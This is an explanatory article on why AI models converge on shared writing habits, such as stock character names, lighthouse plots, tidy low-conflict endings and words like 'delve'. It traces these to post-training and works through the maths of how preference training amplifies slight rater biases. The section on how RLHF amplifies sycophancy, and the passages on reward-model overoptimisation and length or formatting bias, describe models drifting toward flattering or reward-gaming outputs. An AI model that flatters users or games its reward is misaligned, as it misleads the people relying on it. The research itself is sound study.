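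Gizmodo reports that Hamilton and Mimno named WildChat as a possible example of a dataset that many laboratories share, which could explain why their models write alike. WildChat supplied most of Olmo's core stories, about 1,800, but they make up such a small share of the dataset that it seems an unlikely source of so strong a habit.

Hamilton and Mimno offer a guess about the cause. When they sorted the post-training stories by topic, they found a lot of fan fiction about Japanese media, video games and American cartoons, along with crude humour and adult content. Olmo 3 rarely writes such things. They suggest that alignment, the part of post-training that teaches a model what to avoid, steers it away from copyrighted characters and sexual material. That leaves harmless, generic fiction, where lighthouse stories are concentrated.

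The paper presents this explanation as speculation and leaves testing it to later work. A simple calculation suggests that it can't be the whole answer. If alignment ruled out nine tenths of the post-training stories and left every core story in place, core stories would make up 39% of the remainder, still far below 88.3%. Some further step, such as amplification during preference training or RL, would have to account for the rest. A researcher could test the explanation by retraining an open model on the same data without the unsafe stories, or without the core ones, and counting how often lighthouses appear in its stories.

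The study has other limits. Hamilton and Mimno chose small models to stretch a budget of $180. They write that larger models in the same families behave similarly and that more complex prompts give similar results, but they give no figures for either claim. All the stories are in English. Their abstract also says that all current models likely used the preference data containing these words, but evidence from one open model can't establish that.

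### Names under other prompts

Names also repeat when a prompt gives the model more to work with. Mozo Quesada and colleagues gave 20 models and model variants a set of five pictograms to work into a story in a fixed order, in English, Spanish, French or German. They measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random share a name. If name *i* occurs *c* times among *N* characters, the chance is

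$$SR = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i - 1)}{N(N - 1)}$$

In a set of 100 characters, 27 called Elias and 73 with names of their own would give 7.1%. The models averaged 7.3%.

"Elara", "Elias" and "Leo" were among the five most common character names in generated stories in all four languages. The five most common generated names overlap with the five most common names registered at birth only in French, where "Leo" tops both lists, accounting for 16.6% of generated characters and 0.7% of births.

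Telling the models to avoid clichéd names did not help, and neither did having them reason before answering. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned each model's 20 favourite names, the chance of a match fell to about 1.6%, but most of the remaining matches came from new favourites. For example, Google's Gemma 3 used "Hemlock" 44 times. The share of English names that appear in American birth records fell from 52% to 20%, because the models used more invented names.

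In a more elaborate method that worked better, the model wrote its story with blanks for the names and then proposed five sets of names. A program chose among them, steering away from names that had already come up often. This reduced the chance of a match to 0.4%, so the models can produce varied names when a separate program tracks which ones have been used. The results of the ban suggest that the underlying habit is settling on a few names, of which "Elias" is only one. A developer who trains a model to avoid one name may therefore find that it overuses another.

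The name a model chooses also depends heavily on the character's role. For *AI Names* (2026), Jochen Voss asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to name a character in a novel, 100 times for each of nine roles. The model named the software developer "Marcus Chen" all 100 times. It named every woman living in York Eleanor, and 99 of the 100 men living there Thomas. Names for a plumber varied more, and the most common, "Mario Castellano", appeared 17 times. For a spaceship pilot, the model used the surname "Voss" 40 times.

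Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *The Ghost Couple*, tested whether such names come in sets. They sent 30 prompts asking for one fictional expert to nine Claude versions, a range of GPT versions and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and sent most of these models 30 more asking for a pair.

| Model | Favourite name | Share of solo prompts | Usual partner | Both names in pair prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Elena Vasquez | 66% | Marcus Chen | 23% |
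| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Aris Thorne | 93% | Lena Petrova | 37% |
| GPT, highest of the versions tested | Elara Voss | 23% | None | None |

They argue that the Claude names occur together far more often than chance would allow, but by their own figures the rate is only about twice chance. Over all nine Claude versions, independent choices would put both names in about 13 of 270 answers, and they appeared together in 26. In Claude Sonnet 4's pair prompts, Elena Vasquez appeared in 60% of answers and Marcus Chen in 30%, so independent choices would put both in 18%, not far from the observed 23%. The pairing is probably real, but much of the effect comes from how common each name is by itself.

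The names also change between model versions. Claude Opus 4 still used an older common name, Elena Rodriguez, in 16% of solo answers, but the name had disappeared by the autumn of 2025. Use of Elena Vasquez fell from 66% in Sonnet 4 to 6% in Sonnet 4.6. Brzozowski and Chung interpret this as deliberate suppression by Anthropic, but a change in training data could have had the same effect. With 30 prompts per condition, 6% is only two answers, so small differences between versions are meaningless.

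A name that is rare on one set of prompts can still be common on another. Sonnet 4.5 never used the name Marcus Chen in Brzozowski and Chung's 30 solo answers, which were mostly about scientists, but Voss got that name every time he asked the same model for a software developer.

### Names that left the stories

Names from generated text have spread across the web because people publish the text without changing them. In his newsletter in 2025, Max Read wrote that he had found 62 books on Amazon credited to "Elara Voss". He found nobody with that name in American public records, no character with it in any book before 2023, and no use of it online before August 2023, so the full name probably did not come from a human author.

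Read finds possible sources for both parts of "Elara Voss" in games with large fan wikis. World of Warcraft has a "Lilian Voss", and a Star Wars game has an "Elara Dorne". This fits the idea that models inherited each part from a human genre, but it doesn't explain why they combined the two or used the result so often.

404 Media's *Chatbots Keep Telling Stories About Lighthouse Keeper 'Elias Thorne'* reports that the software engineer Daniel May found almost no Google searches for "Elias Thorne" until late 2025, then a sharp rise in early 2026. Stories about this character now appear in self-published books, YouTube videos and fake news sites.

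Brzozowski and Chung searched for the names to find AI-written pages. Elena Vasquez and Marcus Chen appeared together as volcano experts on a Spanish-language site, as faculty of an institute whose portraits look AI-generated (one shows a quill floating in the air), and as customers in testimonials. Real people have these names too, but in the cases the researchers document, they found nobody with that name working in the stated field at the stated institution.

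The researchers found the largest cluster on Zenodo, a CERN-run repository that gives each upload a permanent identifier. A search for two nonexistent journals returned 1,655 papers. The papers carry publication dates between 2020 and 2023, but their identifiers show that 99% were registered in March and April 2026. Elena Vasquez is the most frequent author, with 77 papers, even though the researchers searched by journal and not by name. The second most frequent, Liam Chen, was not a favourite name of any model they tested, so searching for models' favourite names would find only part of such a collection.

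On ResearchGate, a network for academics, the number of pages pairing surnames that AI models favour rose from December 2025 to a peak of 62 a month in April 2026. Pages with comparable surnames that no model favours stayed between 2 and 11 a month. Surnames linked to Claude, Gemini and GPT all became more common in the same month, regardless of when each model was released, which suggests that the people producing fake papers started using several models at about the same time. These pages can end up in later training data, so one model's default names could spread to other models.

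### Plots and endings

Researchers have measured how tidy generated plots are in much more detail than how hopeful they are. The largest comparison, *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), used 10,272 published short stories. A model wrote a prompt that could have led to each one, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 then wrote stories from those prompts. Another model studied a sample and proposed 304 questions about narrative choices, such as whether the protagonist's decisions or outside events resolve the plot. Gemini 3 Flash answered them for all 61,608 stories.

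| Feature | Human stories | Model stories |
|---|---|---|
| The protagonist's choice resolves the plot | 46% | 69% |
| Inner understanding or acceptance resolves the main events | 27% | 47% |
| The narrator comments on the theme | 52% | 77% |
| No subplots | 57% | 79% |
| Morally ambivalent protagonist | 59% | 38% |

People who checked 240 of Gemini's answers largely agreed with them (a kappa of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). But the prompts may have widened the gaps. Each had to convey the theme of the original story, and the example that Russell and colleagues print describes events "forever altering" the heroine's outlook. A model that follows such a prompt closely will tend to spell out the theme and end on an inner change, while the human author had no prompt.

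These habits lie in the story rather than the wording, so removing em dashes from a model's output would not change them. When Russell and colleagues had Gemini rewrite the clichés and overblown passages in 278 of its own stories, a classifier that used only the narrative features could still tell them apart from human stories almost as well as before.

Their results give little evidence about whether the endings are happy, though, because none of the 30 features that best separate human from model stories measures this. Gemini wrote the tidiest endings of the five models but also the bleakest settings, with 88% of its stories rated bleak and oppressive.

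The best direct evidence that generated stories favor happy endings comes from *Are Large Language Models Capable of Generating Human-Level Narratives?* (2024), which sorted stories written by people and by GPT-4 according to the rise and fall of the hero's fortunes. Stories of steady decline made up 14.6% of the human set and 1.3% of GPT-4's. Stories in which the hero falls, recovers and falls again made up 9.3% of the human set and 1.7% of GPT-4's. Steady rises were more common in GPT-4's stories, at 13.0% compared with 4.4% for people. More than half of GPT-4's stories had the hero get into trouble and get out again, which was also the most common arc in the human set. The paper suggests preference training as a possible cause but doesn't test it.

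Later work is consistent with this. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), from the University of Bergen, collected 11,800 stories that GPT-4o mini wrote for 236 countries. In the usual plot, a protagonist lives in or returns to a small town and settles a minor conflict by reconnecting with tradition. The study has no human-written stories for comparison, and the published version was still awaiting peer review.

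*Evaluating LLM Story Generation through Large-scale Network Analysis of Social Structures* (2025) compared models with people and found friendlier relationships between characters in generated science fiction. It measured those relationships rather than how the stories ended.

In *Directional Alignment and Narrative Agency in Human-LLM Co-Writing* (2026), people and a model took turns writing. The model's turns were more positive on average, but by less than a quarter of the typical spread between turns. So there is good evidence that models released in 2026 write tidy endings, and it is reasonable to extrapolate from older models that these endings are also hopeful.

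In *CASPER in the Machine*, Brei, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used categories from literary theory to classify characters written by eight models from four families. The generated characters were more stylized than human-written ones, more likely to change during the story, more often symbolic, and less often mysterious or confusing. A symbolic protagonist who learns something suits an ending in which the character reaches an inner understanding.

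### Where the conflict disappears

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Flattening*, studied when a model's fiction changes during training by comparing four versions of Olmo's 32B model: the base model and the versions after SFT, after DPO and after RL with verifiable rewards. Each version continued 3,023 stories from *The New Yorker* and 330 by non-professional or workshop writers, cut off at four points between 40% and 90% of the way through. A classifier then labelled the main emotion of every sentence.

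These are the results for the *New Yorker* stories:

| Share of sentences | Human ending | Base model | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict | about 20% | about 47% | about 7.5% |
| Surprise or curiosity | about 21% | about 33% | about 13% |
| Neutral | about 29% | about 13% | about 45% |

The base model wrote more than twice as much conflict as the human authors, while the finished model wrote well under half as much as they did. The calm of generated fiction therefore came from post-training, not from the pretraining text. The shares of sad and warm sentences stayed fairly stable after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so the stories became flatter without becoming much more cheerful.

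Li and colleagues also measured how evenly a story moves from topic to topic. They converted each sentence into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, took the distance between neighbouring sentences as the size of a jump, and divided the standard deviation of the jumps by their mean:

$$CV = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Stories score higher when they linger on one subject and then jump to another than when they move in equal steps. The human stories averaged 0.105 and the base model's averaged 0.096. This model's average fell to 0.089 after SFT on example answers and to 0.081 after DPO on preference pairs, then stayed there after verifiable-reward training.

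Two features of the design limit that conclusion. The base model received only the raw story, while the later versions also received an instruction to continue it, so the instruction may explain part of the difference between base and SFT. The gap between human and model stories also depends on which human stories are used. Conflict and surprise together make up about 41% of sentences in the *New Yorker* stories but only 23% in those from a free self-publishing site, and the finished model fell only about 6 points short of the self-published stories.

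Li and colleagues also compared base and tuned versions of Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3. Conflict and surprise were lower in the tuned versions of all three. On the *New Yorker* stories, they fell from 55–68% of sentences to 33–39%, slightly below the human 41%, while Olmo dropped to about 20%. The size of the drop therefore depends on the developer.

Training against a model judge could produce such flatness if the judge preferred it, and some judges apparently do. On EQ-Bench, a creative-writing leaderboard that relies on model judges, stories that models wrote from a plain prompt rank above short stories from *The New Yorker*. In *Spoiler Alert*, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tried to measure what such judges overlook. At every sentence of a story, they had a model predict the ending 100 times from the text so far, and defined tension as the share of predictions that were wrong.

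By this measure, the *New Yorker* stories rank far above the generated ones. A developer that used a judge like EQ-Bench's to reward stories in training could therefore be pushing its model towards predictable endings, though no company has said which judge, if any, it uses for fiction.

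## How training turns a slight preference into a habit

A reward model or model judge can produce a tic even if it favours it only slightly. Preference training pushes a model towards answers that score higher, and it can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often the tic appears. The size of that difference depends on the objective the developer sets.

### From a score to a frequency

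In the standard form of RL on preference data, the developer maximises the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

Here π(y) is the model's probability of giving answer *y* to a given prompt, π₀(y) is the starting model's probability of giving it, and r(y) is the score. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of ln(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the answers the model now writes. It is 0 when the two models are identical. The coefficient β sets the weight of this penalty.

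Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show what the best possible model for this objective looks like. Writing the score as β ln e^{r(y)/β} and collecting everything under one logarithm gives

$$J(\pi) = \beta \ln Z - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*), \qquad \pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Only the second term depends on π, and a divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when π equals π\*.

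If two answers are equally good except that one contains a feature that adds δ to its score, training multiplies the odds of that answer against the other by e^{δ/β}. If answers with and without the feature are otherwise alike in quality, training multiplies the feature's overall odds by the same factor.

Suppose raters choose the answer with the feature 55% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, δ is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20. Suppose also that the starting model uses the feature in 5% of its answers, or odds of 0.053 to 1. At β = 0.1 the factor is about 7.4, so the odds rise to 0.39 and the feature appears in about 28% of answers. At β = 0.05 the factor is about 55, and the feature appears in about 74% of answers.

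The table gives the final share of answers with the feature for other preferences, always starting from 5%.

| Raters choose the answer with the feature | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% of the time | 4.1% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 51% | 5.2% | 7.3% | 10.5% |
| 55% | 6.0% | 28% | 74% |
| 60% | 7.3% | 75% | 99% |

At β = 1, training multiplies the odds by the raters' ratio, 55 to 45. At β = 0.1 it multiplies them by the tenth power of that ratio, and at β = 0.05 by the twentieth. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that if 51% of raters prefer one of two answers, a model that maximises the score with no penalty will always give that one. The first row shows that a slight dislike can nearly eliminate a feature, so a fall as steep as the one in Claude's em dashes would not require a strong dislike.

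Only the ratio δ/β matters, so a value of β can't be interpreted without knowing the scale of the scores. Xiao and colleagues ran their experiments at 0.1, 0.5 and 1. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026), which trains image generators, uses 0.01 and 0.02, but with a different kind of reward. The values used to train current commercial models are not public.

The formula takes δ as given, so it shows that a small preference would be enough but doesn't show that raters have one. The cause of a habit also can't be inferred from its rate alone. A rate of about 75% could come from raters who chose the feature 55% of the time and a β of 0.05, or from raters who chose it 60% of the time and a β of 0.1. It could also come from copying, without any preference. Evidence of a preference has to come from the preference data or the scorer, such as the lean towards "rather than" among HelpSteer2's human raters.

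### What real training does differently

Training usually stops before the model reaches π\*. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) compared runs with different penalties, using a second reward model as a stand-in for the true preference. The penalty affected true quality much as stopping early did, and the researchers set it to zero in their other RL runs. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) report in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* that Olmo 3's RL stage has no penalty either. In runs like these, the length of training largely determines how far a preference grows. Xiao and colleagues note that stopping early reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because training still moves toward the same target.

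Step-by-step training can also widen gaps between answers that score the same. Suppose a model names its hero Elias in 60% of stories and Tomas in 20%, and garbles the other 20%. Stories with either name score 1 and garbled stories score 0, so the average is 0.8. In the simplest form of RL, an update raises each answer in proportion to its current probability times its score minus the average. Elias gains 0.6 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.12, while Tomas gains 0.2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.04. The exact formula would have kept the original three-to-one ratio between the names. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026) describes this as a "rich-get-richer" loop. It could help explain why one developer's model settles on "Elias" and another's on "Mara", if they began with different favourites, though nobody has shown this for names.

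Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that the change in how often a behaviour appears depends on its covariance with e^{r/β} across the starting model's answers. Training can therefore amplify features that merely accompany good answers, such as em dashes in clear explanations. The change is also proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the behaviour's starting rate, so training has little effect on behaviours the starting model almost never shows.

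Shapira and colleagues tested whether selecting high-scoring answers increases or reduces sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistake. For each prompt, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with public reward models. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of prompts. When the researchers generated several new answers to one of these prompts and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as the number of candidates grew. On the other prompts, it became less common. The experiment selects among finished answers without retraining the model, and it measures agreement, not style, but it supports the central prediction that selection shifts behaviour towards whatever scores higher on average.

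### Length and formatting

Answer length is the best-documented example. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Goyal and colleagues (2023) studied RL with reward models in three settings and found that most of the gain in reward came from longer answers. Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. They traced the bias mainly to the reward models, which easily learn to favour length from preference data. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that raters may unconsciously take longer answers to be more thorough.

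Formatting followed the same pattern. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) found that human evaluators, GPT-4 and leading reward models all strongly favoured lists, links, bold text and emojis. Adding biased data amounting to less than 1% of the training set was enough to bias a reward model significantly. Training readily exploited such biases because a model can change its formatting more easily than it can improve its content. The same is probably true of antithesis, which fits into an answer on almost any subject.

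*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that DPO-type training goes past the point where answers improve, even though DPO has no reward model to exploit. The paper also found that smaller models rely more on simple features such as length.

The extra score need not come from people. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) measured how well a set of superficial features predicted which answer would win. On average, the features had a correlation of +0.36 with the choices of trained preference models and −0.12 with human choices. RL would amplify the models' preference for these features, even though people tended to choose against them.

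*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reward models also score equally good answers differently. The researchers collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts. Reward models' scores matched the average human ratings less closely among answers of similar quality. Some of that drop is expected, because any two measures correlate less once the clearly good and clearly bad cases are removed. Still, if a reward model scores two equally good answers differently, training will favour one for no reason a rater would recognise.

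### Why scoring misses repetition

The reward r(y) depends on a single answer, so a model that writes the same pleasant story 1,000 times gets the same total reward as one that writes 1,000 different stories of equal quality. A human rater who compares two answers to one prompt can't penalise the repetition either, because the rater hasn't read the other 998. Readers notice a tic only after seeing it many times, and the data doesn't record that experience.

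Korbak and colleagues argue that this problem would remain even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. If one answer were the best, plain reward maximisation would produce it every time, and people would not want a model that writes only that. The divergence penalty depends on the whole distribution, but it measures distance from the starting model. If the starting model already repeats itself, the penalty helps preserve the repetition.

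Some newer methods score answers as a group. *Creative Priming* (2026) describes one called DARLING, in which a classifier sorts the answers to a prompt by meaning and the reward is quality multiplied by

$$D_i = \frac{G - n_i}{G - 1}$$

where G is the number of answers in the group and n is the number in the same class as answer *i*. If six of eight stories share a plot, D is 0.29 for each of them and 1 for a story unlike the rest. With qualities of 0.8 and 0.6, the common story earns 0.23 and the unusual one earns 0.6.

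A reward like this could reduce the number of lighthouse stories. It would do much less about em dashes, since eight stories with different plots can all be full of them. It also compares only answers to the same prompt, so it would miss a phrase that a user sees in an email, a summary and a poem. Another group-based method, in *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), gives no diversity reward when the answers in a group are too similar, so it can't help once a model has collapsed completely.

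### How developers could converge independently

Developers train their base models on much the same web text. They may also use similar raters. Korbak and colleagues wrote in 2022 that most studies recruited raters only from the United States or from the United States and Southeast Asia. Developers that use the same model as a judge train on the same preferences.

Under the formula, two companies' models could develop the same habit even if their raters' preferences differed slightly. If one company's raters chose a feature 54% of the time and another's 56%, then at β = 0.05 the feature would rise from 5% of answers to about 57% at the first company and 87% at the second. Readers would find both models full of it, though neither company had copied the other. If a third company's raters chose the feature 48% of the time, its model would use it in about 1% of answers. Training can therefore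 produce shared habits where companies' raters lean the same way, and habits particular to one company's models where raters lean slightly in different directions.

This is still only a possibility, because no one has published an experiment that trained several models with separate groups of similar raters and compared the results. Distillation would also lead models to share common phrases. Arbitrary details, such as a particular surname, are better for telling the two explanations apart, since similar raters have no obvious reason to agree on them.

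### Evidence that post-training narrows output

Researchers call the narrowing of a model's output to a few favoured answers mode collapse. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared the stages of post-training. RL against a reward model reduced the variety among answers to one prompt and made answers to different prompts more alike, as a verbal tic would. Mozo Quesada and colleagues cite later work by Liu that traces the loss of variety to the DPO stage. After preference training, for 40–79% of the questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, the answers to each question had essentially the same meaning. Developers may want that for factual questions, though.

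Jiang and colleagues had 25 models each answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times. They measured the similarity of the answers on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's answers was above 0.8. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, averaging 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a metaphor about time, most of the models compared it to a river. Jiang and colleagues did not identify the cause but suggested shared data and contamination as possibilities.

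A year later, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that answers to the same prompt are bound to resemble each other. Even when two answers expressed different ideas, their similarity was typically about 0.7, and 20–32% of such pairs scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, so some excess similarity remains, but neither team collected human answers to the same prompts. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 metaphor topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. The river still appeared in 80.5% of 750 time metaphors from 15 newer models. People might often use it too, so this figure alone doesn't measure how much training added.

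Karouzos and colleagues compared versions of the same model, which comes closer to isolating the effect of training. They followed three lines of Olmo 3 7B through post-training on 15 tasks, generated 16 answers per prompt, and measured the average difference in meaning between answers. The table shows each stage's effect in percentage points of the base model's variety.

| Line | SFT | DPO | RL | Variety left |
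|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL only, no SFT or DPO | – | – | −7 | 93% |

The Think model lost most of its variety in supervised fine-tuning, before training used any preference data. Its fine-tuning examples came from only two other models. The Instruct model learned from a broader set of sources, lost less at that stage and then lost much more in DPO. Amplified preferences can explain some of the loss in DPO but not the loss in supervised fine-tuning, which looks more like copying.

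On creative writing, the 16 stories amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones for the base model and 2.6 for the finished models. A model judge still preferred the finished models' stories more than 97% of the time. The finished Think model's wording became more varied even as its stories became more alike, so measuring vocabulary alone would have missed the collapse. On other tasks, some of the variety was lost because the models gave fewer wrong answers. In one set of programming problems, 38% of the loss remained when Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers.

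The RL-only models wrote stories nearly as varied as the base model's and won only about half of their comparisons with it. Their training did not reward good fiction, so there was no preference about stories for it to amplify.

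## Models before and after tuning, and what human raters chose

Post-training made Olmo 3's answers more alike in meaning. To study whether it also creates the shared style, researchers have compared the grammar and vocabulary of a base model with those of its tuned version. Reinhart, Brown and colleagues did this with Meta's Llama 3 in *Do LLMs write like humans?* (2024), which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in February 2025.

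### Grammar before and after tuning

Reinhart and colleagues started from 12,000 texts of six types: academic articles, news, blogs, podcast transcripts, film and television scripts, and out-of-copyright fiction. They took about 1,000 words of each text, gave the first half to six models, and had each model write the next 500 words. They compared the results with the human second half. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and tuned ("Instruct") versions of Llama 3 8B and Llama 3 70B. The researchers told the tuned models to match the style, tone and diction of the original text.

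Researchers counted 66 features of grammar and word type, from a list by the linguist Douglas Biber, in text by people and by language models. The tuned models used present participial clauses two to five times as often as people did. A sentence by GPT-4o contains two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." The tuned models also used nominalizations, which are nouns such as "consumption" made from verbs or adjectives, 1.5 to 2 times as often as people did. GPT-4o used passives that don't name who did the action about half as often as people did. On each of these features, the Llama base models were closer to the human rate.

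Some habits were already there before tuning. All four Llama versions, base and tuned, joined clauses with "and" more often than people did and used words such as "barely" and "nearly" less often. Both GPT-4o models did the opposite. Since Llama's base models already have these habits, this part of a developer's house style probably comes from pretraining.

Reinhart and colleagues also trained classifiers to separate each model's texts from human ones using only the 66 rates. They built a second collection from the Corpus of Contemporary American English, then trained the classifiers on one collection and tested them on the other. Random guessing would be right half the time.

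| Model | Texts classified correctly |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 96% |
| GPT-4o | 95% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 92% |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 90–91% |
| Llama 3 8B base | 74–75% |
| Llama 3 70B base | 73–75% |

Tuning made Llama's text much easier to recognise, while model size hardly mattered. This is evidence against AI-written web pages or human genres being the main source of these grammatical features, because both would have affected the base model too.

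The study has two weaknesses. Only the tuned models received an instruction, as in Li and colleagues' study of Olmo's stories, so the prompt may account for part of the gap. GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini also used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people, but figures for single words are as rough as Graphite's largest multiples, because a word that people use once per million appears only about four times in the human halves.

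### Other before-and-after comparisons

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) also used Biber's features and tested how well models continue human texts of many genres. The base version of Llama 3.1 did best overall, and OpenAI's davinci-002, the oldest base model tested, also did very well. The paper suggests that davinci-002 benefited from being the last model trained on data without synthetic text, although the newer Llama model did better. The tuned version of GPT-3.5 failed on some texts, continuing them all in much the same style regardless of the original. *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025), by the same team, adds that models matched human style better in English than in Czech.

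Some uniformity in sentence length is present before tuning, however. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* found that six base models kept a larger share of their sentences between 10 and 30 tokens than journalists did.

*From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) seems to go further against Reinhart and colleagues, but the two results are compatible. It measured 24 style features in 13 models, both base and tuned, and found that between 15 and 23 of them diverged in every model, with no improvement in the tuned models. However, it counted any difference above 10% as divergence, so a base model that used a feature 1.2 times as often as its reference and a tuned model that used it five times as often would each count as one divergence. Base models deviate on many features, and tuning can make some of those deviations much larger.

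*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) found that post-training made models' writing less like human writing and more like the text that AI detectors flag. This result alone is weak evidence of a change in style, because developers probably train detectors largely on chatbot answers, which should make them flag tuned models more readily. In a more informative second experiment, the paper recorded the internal activations (the numbers that pass between a network's layers) of a base model and its tuned version, and estimated the direction in which tuning had shifted them. Subtracting that direction while the tuned model wrote reduced the AI-like style without retraining, so at least part of the style corresponds to a change that researchers can locate inside the network.

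Tuning can also remove a habit. Freeburg counted four em dashes in 8,186 words from the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and none in 9,241 words from the tuned version.

### The stage and the rater

Comparing a model before and after post-training shows that a habit appeared during post-training, but not at which step. Researchers can separate the steps only if the developer releases the versions in between. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) used the Allen Institute's OLMo 2, which has such versions, and measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens under the model.

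| OLMo 2 model | Drop in branching factor at SFT | Drop at DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7B | 42.3% | 20.5% |
| 13B | 14.9% | 25.6% |

The 7B model lost more at the SFT stage and the 13B model lost more at the DPO stage, so a developer's recipe alone doesn't determine which step matters most. The paper also followed a public set of models that split into two branches after supervised fine-tuning. One used DPO, and the other used PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm that trains against a separate reward model. On story writing, the branching factor fell from 2.35 to 2.17 with DPO and to 2.19 with PPO, so using a reward model made almost no difference.

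Comparing every intermediate version of a model can't show whether people or another model rated the answers. If a habit appears at the DPO stage, the chosen answers must have differed from the rejected ones in some way that favoured it, but the same choices would produce the same model whoever made them. Testing whether human raters' preferences led to the habit requires data on their choices, and the research on "delve" is the most direct attempt to get it.

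### The search for the source of "delve"

In early 2024, readers noticed that "delve" had become much more common in scientific papers. To find more such words, Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, compared biomedical abstracts from 2020 and 2024 in the PubMed database. They picked 50 words whose use had risen sharply for no obvious reason, leaving out words like "omicron". They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write about 10,000 abstracts from summaries of real ones. Of the 50 words, 21 were also much more common in ChatGPT's abstracts than in the originals, including "delve" in four forms, "intricate", "underscore", "realm" and "showcasing".

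Juzek and Ward then considered seven possible reasons for the overuse. They couldn't test several of them because companies don't publish the necessary information.

| Possible source | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Counted the words in public collections that resemble it | Most are far rarer there than in ChatGPT's abstracts |
| Example answers used in fine-tuning | No direct test | Open |
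| Architecture | Compared Llama 2 before and after tuning, since both versions share it | Probably not the main cause |
| Algorithms, such as the one that cuts text into tokens | Same comparison | Probably not the main cause |
| Being asked for scientific prose | No direct test | Open |
| Human feedback | Same comparison, plus an experiment with raters | Mixed |
| Settings such as temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks words | No test | Open |

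Juzek and Ward's study ruled nothing out. They report finding no evidence that training data, architecture or algorithms were the cause, but they still suspect that model choices and training data play some part. Later work has sometimes overstated their conclusion. For instance, *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) credits them with concluding that preference tuning is the most likely origin.

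The evidence on pretraining text is strong for some words and weak for others. These are rates per million words:

| Word | ChatGPT-3.5 | GPT-4o mini | arXiv abstracts | News and transcripts | PubMed | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| delves | 183.2 | 23.0 | 3.2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| intricate | 163.0 | 316.1 | 17.9 | 4.8 | 6.2 | 2.1 |
| underscores | 60.4 | 1,048.9 | 5.0 | 1.9 | 4.9 | 0.9 |
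| surpasses | 4.0 | 4.2 | 11.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| boasts | 5.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 14.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 |

No plausible mixture of such sources comes near ChatGPT's rate for "delves". But four of the 21 words ("surpasses", "surpassing", "realm" and "boasts") are more common in at least one human collection than in ChatGPT-3.5's abstracts. ChatGPT may have carried "boasts" from news writing into scientific writing, as would be expected if its word choices came from other human genres.

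Juzek and Ward compared Llama 2 before and after tuning using per-word entropy, which they treated as a measure of how surprising a text is to a model. The base model's values were almost the same for human abstracts (1.616) and ChatGPT's (1.633). The tuned version's values were 1.051 for human abstracts and 0.886 for ChatGPT's, so ChatGPT's were clearly less surprising to it. This fits the idea that tuning teaches a model to expect words like the 21 studied. But ChatGPT's abstracts also differ from human ones in sentence structure and much else, and the measure doesn't isolate those words. The gap was also much smaller in the tuned 8B version of Llama 3, at 1.174 for human abstracts and 1.165 for ChatGPT's.

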